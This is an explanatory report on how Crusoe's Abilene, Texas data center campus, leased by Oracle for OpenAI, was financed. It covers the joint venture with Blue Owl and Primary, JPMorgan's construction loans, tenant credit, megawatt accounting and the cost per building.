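# The $11.6 billion financing of Crusoe's data center for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas

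## The companies in the Abilene project and how a leased data center is financed

On 21 May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a data center under construction for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had secured $11.6 billion in debt and equity. The developer, Crusoe (2025), announced the same day that the campus would grow from two buildings to eight. With the money already raised for the first two buildings, the financing totaled $15 billion.

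A data center is a building full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the Abilene campus to train and run its AI models, but it doesn't own the buildings or the chips inside them. Oracle is the tenant and owes the rent.

| Company | Role at Abilene | What it owns there |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Provides the site | The land and the electrical infrastructure |
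| Crusoe | Developer and part owner | A share of the buildings |
| Blue Owl | Investor | A share of the buildings, through its funds |
| Primary Digital Infrastructure | Investor and adviser | A small share of the buildings |
| JPMorgan Chase | Lender | No share; it is owed repayment of the construction debt |
| Oracle | Tenant | The chips |
| OpenAI | User | Neither buildings nor chips |

Lancium prepares large sites with a power supply for other companies to build on. Its role "begins and ends" there, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Crusoe leases the land under the buildings from Lancium, according to *Lancium*, an entry in Baxtel's industry directory.

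Crusoe, funds managed by Blue Owl, and Primary Digital Infrastructure set up a joint venture to own and finance the buildings. Crusoe began in 2018 as a cryptocurrency miner, running its computers on natural gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off. Its leaders said in May 2025 that they had never built anything close to the size of Abilene, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. A funding round in September 2026 valued the company at about $30.9 billion, according to TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026).

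Blue Owl is a New York asset manager that was investing $273 billion of other people's money in March 2025. It supplies long-term capital to Abilene and leaves operations to others, as Data Center Frontier's *Blue Owl Builds a Capital Platform for the Hyperscale AI Era* (2026) explains. Primary is far smaller and was less than a year old at the time of the deal, but its founders had run some of the largest data center companies. It put in comparatively little money and mainly brought the other parties together. "Primary essentially put the deal together," its co-founder John Sheputis told Bisnow, though that is Primary's own view. The firm was connected to both sides of the deal, since its chief investment officer, Bill Stein, was also an adviser to Crusoe when the joint venture began.

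JPMorgan led the lenders, whose loan made up most of the $11.6 billion. Oracle is best known for database software, but it is also a hyperscaler, a company that runs cloud data centers at very large scale. It rents the buildings, buys the chips and provides the computing power to OpenAI.

The name most often attached to the project, Stargate, has been used inconsistently. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years, with initial equity from OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX. By September 2025, a joint announcement published by SoftBank (2025) used the name for OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", with Abilene as the flagship site. Stargate is not a federal government initiative, although a law firm's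 notice on the first Abilene loan, Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development of* (2025), described it as one. President Trump unveiled it at the White House, but OpenAI did not list the US government among the funders. Stargate also does not own the Abilene buildings. In March 2026, PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026) still listed the owner as the joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary.

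### From the lease to the long-term debt

In a build-to-suit project, the developer designs the building for one tenant, which signs a lease before construction. Developers of offices or warehouses sometimes build first and look for tenants afterwards. Crusoe (2024) used the term "build-to-suit" for the first two Abilene buildings, which one Fortune 100 company had leased in full months before it could move in.

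The lease comes first because the rent has to pay for everything else. A common arrangement is an initial term of 15 years with options for the tenant to extend, according to *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. Rating agencies give little or no weight to the extensions because the tenant can decline them, so the debt has to fit the first 15 years. Lenders also prefer a "triple-net" lease, under which the tenant pays the taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. This makes the owner's income nearly fixed, like the interest on a bond.

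Once the project has a tenant, the owners form a company whose only business is the project and put equity into it. Equity is the owners' own money, which is repaid only after the lenders and takes the first losses if the project loses value. In a typical joint venture, the developer contributes permits, expertise and management while an investment fund provides most of the cash, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom*, an overview by another law firm, Foley & Lardner. At Abilene the investors came in early, through what Crusoe in 2024 called a "forward takeout", an investor's advance commitment to fund or take over a project on agreed terms. This lets the developer know who will pay for the building before it is finished.

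Lenders provide the rest. Their share of the project's cost is called the loan-to-cost ratio. According to Foley & Lardner, it is often 60% to 80% for a data center with a creditworthy tenant. At 70%, a bank lends $700 million toward a $1 billion building and the owners put in $300 million. If the tenant fails and the building sells for $800 million, the bank gets its $700 million back (leaving aside interest and legal costs) and the owners get the remaining $100 million. The bank loses money only if the building sells for less than $700 million.

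This first debt is a construction loan, which typically runs for three to five years, long enough to build the data center and start operating it (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperscaler Data Centers*). Before releasing any money, the bank expects to see the signed lease, a construction contract with a guaranteed maximum price, an appraisal, and reports from a technical consultant and an environmental assessor. If the borrower defaults, the bank can seize the buildings and the lease, but it has only limited recourse to the owners' other assets. Banks therefore ask the owners for extra promises during construction, such as to complete the building, pay for cost overruns, or cover the interest until the rent starts.

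The borrower draws a construction loan in stages as the work proceeds, and pays interest on what it has drawn. The announced size of a loan can therefore be much larger than the amount borrowed so far. S&P Global (2026) estimated that lenders "committed" about $122 billion to US data center properties in 2025, and chose that word because some of the reported sums were the maximum that the borrower could draw. The $11.6 billion for Abilene should likewise be read as money available for six buildings, not money spent by 21 May 2025.

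A loan of several billion dollars on a single site is a lot for one bank to hold, so the arranging bank normally syndicates it, selling parts to other banks, institutional lenders and infrastructure debt funds. If buyers are scarce, the bank that has already committed the money has to keep more of the loan than it wanted. Reports differ on whether JPMorgan was the only lender at Abilene. Bisnow named only JPMorgan as the lender, while Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025) described a consortium led by JPMorgan. Developers can also borrow from private credit funds, which move faster and accept more construction risk but charge more.

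Once the building works and the tenant is paying, the risk of faulty or late construction is gone. The owners can then refinance the construction loan with longer-term debt, such as a term loan, notes sold privately to institutions, or bonds backed by the rent. This debt is cheaper, and the owners can often borrow more against the finished building than against the building site, which lets them take out some of their equity.

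The construction lender usually depends on a refinancing to be repaid, since three to five years of rent from a 15-year lease will not pay off the loan. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* cautions that refinancing earlier data centers may not be straightforward, in part because chip technology changes so quickly. Some projects avoid the problem by borrowing for the long term from the start. According to ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*, investors bought notes in October 2025 to finance Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which is 80% owned by Blue Owl's funds. The notes run until 2049 and cover both construction and roughly 20 years of operation. The Abilene project used a construction loan, which is more common.

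### Why the tenant's credit counts for more than the developer's

When a bank lends to an established company, it looks at that company's profits and debts. The borrower in a project like Abilene has no history and no other business. Its income will be the rent from one tenant, so the bank has to judge whether that tenant will still be paying in ten or fifteen years.

Credit ratings are the standard answer to that question. Agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay, and grades of BBB- or higher (Baa3 on Moody's scale) count as investment grade. Anything lower is "junk", which many cautious investors avoid. Clifford Chance reports that when data center debt reaches the bond market, every agency treats the tenant's credit as the most important factor. The tenant's credit, together with any guarantee behind the rent, limits how high the debt can be rated.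 A well-drafted lease can bring the rating closer to that limit but cannot raise the limit.

Dhaval Shah, a speaker at a roundtable published as IFR's *PFI Data Centre Roundtables 2025* (2025), said that data centers are not especially complex to build or run, so the rating depends on the contracts and the company on the other side of them. John Medina, an analyst at Moody's, told Bisnow that a long lease to a highly rated tenant makes the property look less speculative, which attracts investors who are usually more conservative.

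The lenders were relying largely on Oracle, which helps explain how Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, could raise billions for a kind of building it had never built. They would probably have been less comfortable if OpenAI had signed the lease instead. A participant at the IFR roundtable remarked that not everyone is at ease with AI companies and tenants below investment grade.

But the lenders' position weakens if Oracle's does. S&P lowered Oracle to BBB-, one notch above junk, in July 2026, as Euronext (2026) reported. On 2 November 2026, Moody's affirmed a rating one notch higher, Baa2, but with a negative outlook, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). A purpose-built data center is also hard to lease to someone else if the tenant leaves.

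The developer still matters, because a half-finished building earns no rent, however good the tenant. During construction the bank depends on the developer to finish on time and within budget, and the completion guarantees are meant to cover that risk. This dependence also helps explain Primary's role in the deal. Sheputis said the experience of Primary's founders gave Oracle, OpenAI and JPMorgan more confidence that the joint venture could deliver.

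### Two ways of counting megawatts

Landlords price large data centers by the megawatt (MW) rather than by floor area. The power supply limits how many chips a tenant such as Oracle can run, and much of the building's cost is for electrical and cooling equipment, which has to be larger to handle more power.

These megawatts are normally IT power, the electricity available to the computers alone. Facility power is larger because it includes cooling and other loads. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus's IT power at 103 MW per building, or 824 MW for all eight. Its facility power is about 1.2 gigawatts (GW), or 1,200 MW, so the computers account for a little over two thirds. Crusoe announced the neighboring site for Microsoft as a 900 MW campus. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 672 MW of IT power there, or about three quarters.

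Public statements often mix IT power and facility power. In May 2025 Crusoe gave the first two buildings as "200+ megawatts", which is IT power, and the whole campus as 1.2 GW, which is facility power. Subtracting one from the other therefore makes each of the six new buildings wrongly appear more than 50% larger than each of the first two. Oracle's September 2026 figure of 618 MW for six buildings again works out at 103 MW each.

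The same release from Crusoe said each building would run up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s", but Crusoe must have meant 50,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, so 50,000 racks would hold 3.6 million. Crusoe's earlier figure was 100,000 GPUs for two buildings. At 50,000 GPUs and 103 MW per building, each GPU has about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment in the racks. At that rate, 3.6 million GPUs would need more than 7 GW, about six times the supply of the entire campus.

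The rental income that repays the debt is the number of megawatts leased times the rent per megawatt. A tenant with the right to give back some of the power can therefore reduce that income even if it keeps its lease. Clifford Chance's lawyers list such rights, along with early termination, among the terms that undercut a bond's cash flow.

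## June 2024 to January 2025: the site, the Oracle lease and the first two buildings

The first two buildings at Abilene had land, a tenant and investors before OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025. Crusoe (2025) said in a March 2025 update that construction began in June 2024. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told The Information in February 2025, "This was all trees and shrubs back in June last year." *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* (Coen, 2025) says the groundbreaking was in late 2022, but that is probably when Lancium started work on the wider site.

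### From bitcoin mining to Abilene

Lochmiller had been a high-frequency trader and had a graduate degree in machine learning. He started Crusoe with Cully Cavness, a childhood friend from an oil and gas family. The company put its bitcoin-mining computers beside remote oil wells that had no pipeline to carry the natural gas away.

Much of the public information about these years comes from Bain Capital Ventures' *Crusoe's Climb*, a friendly account by one of the company's first investors. Bain's July 2018 investment memo mentioned AI as a possible later use of the power, but the firm invested for the bitcoin mining and regarded AI as a bonus. Other early investors asked Lochmiller why he didn't stick to bitcoin. By 2022 Crusoe was also putting computers next to wind and solar farms. Parts of Texas had more wind and solar power than the transmission lines could carry to the cities, and the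 price of electricity there often fell below zero.

In January 2024 Lochmiller heard about a request for bids to build a 100 MW data center. Most bidders proposed to take two and a half years, but Lochmiller thought Crusoe could do it in about one. The usual data center regions, such as Northern Virginia, did not have enough spare power. However, Lochmiller was friends with the head of Lancium, which was preparing a site in Abilene for bitcoin mining. Lancium had just completed a 100 MW substation to connect the site to the high-voltage grid, and had approval to expand it to 1 GW. Such upgrades can take years, so a builder starting with bare land elsewhere would have had little chance of finishing within a year.

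Crusoe then approached Oracle, which had only about 3% of the cloud market and wanted to build quickly. On 18 July 2024 Crusoe and Lancium announced a 200 MW data center as the first phase of a 1.2 GW campus, with power due in 2025 (Crusoe, 2024). They did not name a tenant. They said each building could hold up to 100,000 GPUs, twice the figure Crusoe gave three months later.

### Why xAI left and OpenAI came in

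Oracle was talking with Elon Musk about Abilene before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, became involved, according to an unnamed source in *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (Ghaffary, Ford and Chang, 2025). Musk's AI company, xAI, already rented Nvidia chips from Oracle, and the two companies were discussing a further deal worth about $10 billion. On 9 July 2024 The Information reported that these talks had ended. *Musk's xAI, Oracle end talks on $10 billion server deal* (Bajwa and Singh, 2024) gives two reported reasons: Musk wanted a supercomputer sooner than Oracle thought possible, and Oracle worried that xAI's preferred location had too little power. That location may not have been Abilene, since Lancium had approval for 1 GW there.

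Musk confirmed publicly that xAI would build its own system and gave speed as the reason. McKay quotes his post in *Musk's xAI Calls off $10 Billion Oracle Server Deal*: "We must have our own hands on the steering wheel." He was right that xAI could move faster alone. It announced the launch of its cluster near Memphis in September 2024, about three months after Crusoe started building at Abilene.

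A source told Reuters that Oracle had already contracted the capacity to another customer. That customer was very likely OpenAI, which had announced a deal with Oracle four weeks before the news about xAI.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had held the exclusive right since 2019 to build new computing infrastructure for it (Nellis and Hu, *Microsoft relaxes data center grip on OpenAI amid $500 billion joint venture*), so the deal that Oracle (2024) announced on 11 June 2024 included Microsoft. The three companies said they would extend Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, onto Oracle's computers to give OpenAI more capacity. They did not mention Abilene or the size of the deal. OpenAI added that it would use Oracle's machines for inference (running finished models) and "other needs" (The Decoder, *OpenAI adds AI capacity in the Oracle cloud*). Pre-training, the first and usually the largest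 stage of making a model, would stay on Microsoft's supercomputers.

That was all the companies confirmed in June. Journalists supplied the connection to Abilene, mostly from unnamed sources:

- OpenAI had agreed to rent hundreds of megawatts at Abilene and had negotiated directly with Oracle, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Says Microsoft Can’t Keep Up With Its Data Center Plans*.
- The deal was worth roughly $10 billion, according to *New York Times* reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?*.
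- Microsoft would technically rent the servers from Oracle and pass them on to OpenAI. This let OpenAI go on calling Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI looks to use data center providers beyond Microsoft*.

The reports differ on how Microsoft came to agree. Six people told the *Times* that Microsoft granted an exception to OpenAI's contract in June 2024. Siegler's *OpenAI's Space Race* quotes The Information's report that the contract already had a provision allowing for such deals. Both accounts could be true if the provision still required Microsoft's consent.

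Deep News' *What Is Microsoft Thinking as OpenAI Backs Oracle?* (2025) summarizes an October 2025 report by The Information that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, and her team agreed on new terms with OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, in the summer of 2024. Under those terms, when OpenAI requested capacity, Microsoft could either provide it or let OpenAI go to another supplier.

OpenAI complained that Microsoft built too slowly. Microsoft was preparing a large site for it in Wisconsin, but badly poured concrete had delayed the work by several months, and Altman pressed the executive in charge of construction to shorten the schedule. Hood's team feared that Microsoft would build everything OpenAI asked for and then fail to earn the money back. In projections reviewed by the *Times*, OpenAI expected its annual computing costs to rise from at least $5.4 billion in 2024 to about $37.5 billion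 by 2029. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was also sensitive to accusations that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, while regulators in the US and Europe were investigating. Letting Oracle take on some of the expansion helped with both of Microsoft's concerns.

How much of Abilene OpenAI took at first is less clear. According to Deep News, OpenAI signed a 1 GW contract with Oracle for a Texas data center in July 2024. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle*, OpenAI was still negotiating in October 2024 to lease the whole site, which was expected to reach nearly 1 GW by mid-2026. The October account fits better with the two buildings with about 200 MW that Crusoe was building. Altman reportedly wanted more because xAI, which had turned Oracle down, might get ahead with its Memphis cluster.

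### The $3.4 billion joint venture and the forward takeout

On 15 October 2024 Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary announced a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first two buildings, with 206 MW of IT power and 998,000 square feet of floor space. The unnamed tenant was to start moving in during the first half of 2025. The same day, SiliconANGLE's *Crusoe’s $3.4B joint venture to build AI data center campus* (2024) named Oracle as the reputed tenant, with OpenAI as the user. In May 2025 Crusoe still declined to discuss its customers. That September, Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud.

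Crusoe could not have paid for the buildings by itself. Even in October 2025, when it raised $1.375 billion, the round valued the whole company at a little over $10 billion. In July 2024 Crusoe had said that "a multibillion-dollar investment" supported the project, without naming the investor. In October 2024 it described the arrangement with Blue Owl and Primary as a "fully funded forward takeout".

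A developer that builds first and looks for an investor afterwards has its cash tied up until it finds one, and can't be sure of the price. A forward takeout avoids this because the investor commits in advance. "Fully funded" indicates that the commitment covered the whole cost. At Abilene the arrangement appears to have worked like this:

1. Oracle signed a long lease on both buildings, so the investors knew who would pay the rent.
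2. Blue Owl's funds and Primary agreed with Crusoe on what it would build and on what terms they would pay for it.
3. The investors put equity into the joint venture, which borrowed the rest.
4. Crusoe designed and built the data center, and the joint venture paid the bills as the work went on.
5. Once Oracle moved in, its rent would go to the joint venture. Crusoe would operate the buildings and keep a share of them, but could use most of its own cash on the next project.

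Crusoe gained from the last step, which Primary's Bill Stein described as letting developers "recycle capital." He said Primary generally buys "stabilized" data centers, meaning finished ones with a tenant already paying rent. The Abilene investors committed earlier, four months into construction and at least two and a half months before the tenant could start moving in, so they were exposed to delays and cost overruns that a buyer of a finished building would avoid. How exposed they were depends on terms the partners did not announce, including the price, each owner's share, and who would pay if Crusoe went over budget.

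### JPMorgan's $2.3 billion loan

On 22 January 2025 the property adviser Newmark (2025) announced that it had arranged a $2.3 billion loan from JPMorgan for the two buildings. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis describes the loan as a construction loan to the joint venture.

The loan came three months after the partners had called the project fully funded. Either they already expected a bank to lend most of the money, or Blue Owl's funds had promised to cover the full $3.4 billion and the loan then reduced what the funds had to put in. The second arrangement would have let construction continue without waiting for the loan.

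The two announcements are enough to work out the basic finances of the first phase:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left for equity | $3.4 billion − $2.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Loan-to-cost | $2.3 billion ÷ $3.4 billion | about 68% |
| Cost per MW of IT power | $3.4 billion ÷ 206 MW | about $16.5 million |
| Loan per MW of IT power | $2.3 billion ÷ 206 MW | about $11.2 million |

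This assumes that the $3.4 billion is the total cost and includes the $2.3 billion loan. Later figures support this. The $11.6 billion raised in May 2025 for six more buildings brought the project's total to $15 billion, which is $11.6 billion plus $3.4 billion. If the loan had been additional, the total would have been $17.3 billion.

A loan-to-cost ratio of 68% is ordinary for a data center with a creditworthy tenant, and it meant that the buildings could sell for nearly a third less than they cost and still cover JPMorgan's loan. The loan's size was less ordinary. Coen compares it with a $600 million loan that a group of banks led by Société Générale had made for a 50 MW data center in Chester, Virginia, another project in which Blue Owl was a partner. The Abilene loan was nearly four times as large, but it was for a much larger project. If the 50 MW at Chester is also IT power, the loan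 there works out at $12 million per MW, slightly more than at Abilene.

Comparing the cost of $16.5 million per MW with other projects requires care. The figure excludes the chips, which belong to Oracle. Two of the campus's eight buildings account for about 300 MW of its 1.2 GW of facility power, and dividing the $3.4 billion by that 300 MW gives only about $11 million per MW. Newmark also mentioned 300 MW of on-site generation. If the $3.4 billion paid for any of it, the buildings themselves cost less per MW than either figure.

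### How Abilene became the first Stargate site

Crusoe had been building for seven months when OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day before Newmark announced the loan.

Altman chose the name Stargate before the company existed, because an early data center design looked like the ring-shaped portal in the 1990s film *Stargate*. Siegler writes in *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* that the original plan was for a project with Microsoft. Altman told Ghaffary and colleagues that the later version took shape in mid-2024, after half a year of pitching it to possible backers. He said he then spent a lot of time on video calls with Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son. A person familiar with the planning said the White House event was arranged in a few days.

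OpenAI said that Stargate would start deploying $100 billion immediately and that building was "currently underway, starting in Texas". It named neither Abilene nor Crusoe. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* said the site was probably Oracle's project in Abilene. Ellison said at the White House that ten data centers were under construction there. But Crusoe was building only two, and it started on the other six around March 2025, according to *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings* (Raffetto, 2025).

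Abilene was a convenient first site because it was already under construction and had a tenant. Stargate's backers could point to it on the day they announced the program, without having paid for the buildings. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025, in an article that Siegler quotes, that Stargate had not invested in the site.

Stargate's own money was also much less than the $500 billion that OpenAI had announced. OpenAI and SoftBank were each to contribute $19 billion at the start, and Oracle and MGX $7 billion each, according to a person who described the agreement to Ghaffary and colleagues. Those contributions total $52 billion. Son said that the partners would finance each site separately with a mix of equity and debt. At the first phase's ratio of debt to equity, $52 billion would support about $160 billion of construction, roughly a third of the announced figure.

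The more practical change for Abilene that day came from Microsoft (2025), which gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before taking it elsewhere. Microsoft also approved additional capacity for OpenAI, "primarily for research and training of models", although seven months earlier OpenAI had said that all pre-training of its leading models would stay with Microsoft. The June 2024 plan had put Microsoft between Oracle and OpenAI, but by May 2025 the *Financial Times* was reporting that Oracle would lease the computing power directly to OpenAI.

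Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies pay to use its models. Nellis and Hu pointed out that this kept OpenAI's main source of revenue off Oracle's machines. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in late 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

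In January 2025 OpenAI had only two buildings in development at Abilene. A person familiar with the loan told Coen that the owners were already considering more.

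## May 2025: the $11.6 billion for six more buildings

Crusoe started work on six more buildings at Abilene in March 2025 and announced the financing for them on 21 May. Company statements and news reports that week each described only part of the deal.

The $11.6 billion figure comes from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI’s Biggest Data Center Secures $11.6 Billion in Funding* (2025). The newspaper described the money as "new funding commitments" and said that Crusoe and Blue Owl were contributing cash. In its release that day, Crusoe (2025) gave the $15 billion total and the construction schedule, but did not mention the $11.6 billion, the lender or the tenant.

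Newmark, which had also arranged the loan for the first two buildings, disclosed the size of this one. CoStar's *First Stargate data center project lands $7.1 billion construction loan* cited Newmark's statement that lenders led by JPMorgan were providing $7.1 billion. The parties finalized the loan on 21 May, according to Commercial Observer. The Information learned of the loan from two people with direct knowledge of the deal and reported that the project was now "fully funded", meaning that investors and lenders had promised enough money to build all eight buildings at the expected cost.

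Crusoe's law firm, Husch Blackwell, announced that the second phase had reached "financial close", meaning that the parties had signed the contracts and the borrower could begin to draw on the loan. The $11.6 billion was therefore a much firmer commitment than Stargate's intended $500 billion.

Crusoe also took on a larger role. When it announced the financing of the first two buildings, it named only Blue Owl's funds and Primary as sponsors, the owners who organize a project and put equity into it. Crusoe described itself as the company that would design, build and operate the data center. For the six new buildings it was also a sponsor, which fits the *Journal*'s report that it was contributing cash, so it had more of its own money to lose if the project failed. The partners did not disclose how much each invested or what share each would own.

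Crusoe expected to connect the six buildings to electricity in mid-2026. That schedule allowed about 15 months for the six, compared with up to a year for the first two. The *Financial Times* reported that the whole data center would be "fully operational" in mid-2026. This is a more demanding target, because Oracle would also have to install and test its computers by then, and 400,000 GPUs would fill more than 5,500 racks.

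### How much was debt and how much was equity

The table sets the new phase beside the first, assuming that the owners' equity covered everything the two loans did not.

| Measure | First two buildings | Six new buildings | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total financing | $3.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Construction loans | $2.3 billion | $7.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Left for equity | $1.1 billion | $4.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
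| Loan-to-cost | 68% | 61% | 63% |
| IT power | 206 MW | 618 MW | 824 MW |
| Loan per MW of IT power | $11.2 million | $11.5 million | $11.4 million |
| Equity per MW of IT power | $5.3 million | $7.3 million | $6.8 million |

Several published figures differ from these:

| Published figure | Where it appeared | Difference from the table |
|---|---|---|
| $9.6 billion in two JPMorgan loans | *Financial Times*, May 2025 | $0.2 billion more debt |
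| About $5 billion in cash from Crusoe and Blue Owl | *Financial Times*, May 2025 | About $0.6 billion less equity |
| About $10 billion borrowed from JPMorgan | *Financial Times*, November 2025 | About $0.6 billion more debt |
| $4 billion for the first phase | Bisnow, May 2025 | $0.6 billion more for the first two buildings |
| $1.4 billion per building | The Information, May 2025 | $3.8 billion less for all eight |

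The $15 billion covers both phases, though Commercial Observer described it as the size of a joint venture for the second phase alone. Blue Owl's co-chief executive, Marc Lipschultz, later described Abilene as "$15 billion through phases one and two" in a television interview posted on Dailymotion.

The $0.2 billion difference over JPMorgan's loans is hard to explain. The *Financial Times* article, which Siegler quotes, gave $7.1 billion for the new loan, so the difference must come from the earlier one. That would make the earlier loan $2.5 billion, although Newmark had announced $2.3 billion in January. JPMorgan may have increased it in the meantime, but none of the parties announced an increase.

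The equity figures probably differ because of rounding and because the newspaper left out Primary, whose contribution was small. If the loans came to $9.6 billion, the owners needed to find $5.4 billion, which "about $5 billion" loosely describes. However, the newspaper wrote that JPMorgan had provided "the bulk" of the debt, so there may have been another, smaller loan that nobody announced. In that case the owners put in less than the table shows, and $4.5 billion is best read as the most they could have contributed to the six new buildings.

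By November the *Financial Times* was putting the debt at "about $10 billion", in an article that The Irish Times reprinted as *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). This is probably the same debt, rounded. Bisnow's figure of $4 billion for the first phase is probably a mistake, since it would bring the total to $15.6 billion.

CoStar and Commercial Observer both report that a group of lenders, rather than JPMorgan alone, financed the six new buildings. TBPN Digest's *Crusoe Energy secures $15B financing for 1.2 GW Abilene data center campus* (2025), a summary of an interview with Lochmiller, lists Bank of America among the lenders. The summary gets Lochmiller's surname wrong, so it is weak evidence on its own. The Information's report that JPMorgan would lend the whole $7 billion may still be accurate if the bank committed to the full loan and then syndicated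 part of it.

### Why the owners paid a larger share

JPMorgan and the other lenders covered 61% of the cost of the six new buildings, compared with 68% for the first two. The new ratio is near the bottom of the usual 60% to 80% range. It gave the lenders more protection, because selling the six buildings for 39% less than they cost would still repay the loan, compared with 32% less for the first two.

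The lenders provided $11.5 million per MW of IT power, slightly more than the $11.2 million of four months earlier, which suggests they had not become much more cautious about Abilene. For comparison, Commercial Observer mentions a $2 billion loan that JPMorgan also provided in 2025, for a 175 MW campus near Salt Lake City. That is $11.4 million per MW, although the 175 MW may not be IT power.

The ratio fell because the new buildings cost more per MW, while the loan per MW grew only slightly. One likely reason is that the lenders based the loan on the rent. If Oracle agreed to a similar rent per MW for all eight buildings, each MW could support about the same debt however much it cost to build. The owners covered nearly all of the extra cost, raising their equity from $5.3 million to $7.3 million per MW.

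### What each building and megawatt cost

The total of $15 billion works out at about $1.9 billion per building. Cost per MW depends on which kind of power the calculation uses:

| Cost | First two buildings | Six new buildings | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per building | $1.70 billion | $1.93 billion | $1.88 billion |
| Per MW of IT power | $16.5 million | $18.8 million | $18.2 million |
| Per MW of facility power | $11.3 million | $12.9 million | $12.5 million |

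By each measure, the six new buildings cost about 14% more than the first two, though they are not larger. Crusoe gave the floor space of the whole campus as about 4 million square feet, or 500,000 per building, and the first two are almost exactly that size. The IT power and planned number of GPUs per building are also the same. At the price of the first two, the other six would have cost $10.2 billion, which leaves about $1.4 billion to explain.

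Part of the $1.4 billion may be for the power plant on the site. In January 2025 Kirkland & Ellis listed 300 MW of on-site generation as a feature of the first two buildings. In May the firm's *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* listed the same 300 MW as part of the eight-building campus, so the partners may have moved some of the plant's cost into the second phase. The plant is unlikely to account for the whole amount, because $1.4 billion for 300 MW would be $4.7 million per MW, which is a lot for gas turbines. Crusoe was also trying to build faster when transformers, chillers and switchgear (the equipment that controls and cuts off electric current) were scarce, which could have raised the price. The partners did not publish a breakdown.

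The Information's figure of $1.4 billion per building is harder to reconcile with the total, because eight buildings at that price would cost $11.2 billion, $3.8 billion less than the joint venture raised. The most plausible explanation is that the $1.4 billion covered only construction and equipment.

An outside estimate supports this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of an AI data center, excluding the computers, at $14 billion per gigawatt of server power. For a 103 MW building, that comes to $1.44 billion, almost exactly The Information's figure. Epoch AI's list of costs includes land, labor, the building shell, and mechanical and electrical equipment. It does not mention the interest a developer has to pay before any rent comes in. Project budgets also usually include fees and a reserve for overruns.

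Even so, $3.8 billion is a large sum for those items. The partners did not disclose the interest rate, but at an assumed 7%, a full year's interest on the whole $9.4 billion would have been about $660 million. The power plant, fees and reserves would then have to account for more than $3 billion. Someone may also have mistakenly divided the new $11.6 billion by all eight buildings, which gives $1.45 billion, although the money was for only six.

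### What the money pays for

The $15 billion pays for the buildings and for the equipment that powers and cools the computers. According to Kirkland & Ellis, the eight buildings contain 32 data halls, the rooms that hold the racks. Each hall therefore has about 26 MW of IT power and space for 12,500 GPUs. Four of these halls have about as much power as the entire 100 MW data center that Crusoe first sought a site for.

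Cooling is a larger part of the work than in older data centers. The GB200 chips give off too much heat for fans and metal heat sinks, so the buildings need pipes that carry liquid directly to the chips. The liquid absorbs the heat, passes through a chiller outside and returns to the chips in a closed loop.

The $15 billion does not cover the chips or Lancium's land and electrical infrastructure. Oracle planned to buy about 400,000 chips for about $40 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*. On those figures, the buildings and chips would cost about $55 billion together, with the buildings making up little more than a quarter. Epoch AI's estimate is much lower, putting the capital cost of the whole campus, including the chips, at $31.2 billion.

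### Commitments and cash

Reuters' *OpenAI's biggest data center secures $11.6 billion in funding, WSJ reports* (2025) summarized the *Journal*'s story the day it appeared but left out the word "commitments". The word matters because the joint venture would draw the loan in stages.

By a rough estimate, the project needed only a small share of the money at first. If Crusoe had spent the $11.6 billion evenly over the 15 months from March 2025, it would have spent about $770 million a month. That comes to no more than about $2 billion by 21 May, less than a fifth of the announced amount. Actual spending is less steady, since builders often have to pay deposits on equipment months before it arrives.

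The owners probably paid for the first weeks of work, which began before the loan existed. Lenders usually want owners to spend much of their equity first, so that the lenders lose little if the project fails early. At $770 million a month, equity of $4.5 billion would have lasted almost six months, until about the end of August 2025.

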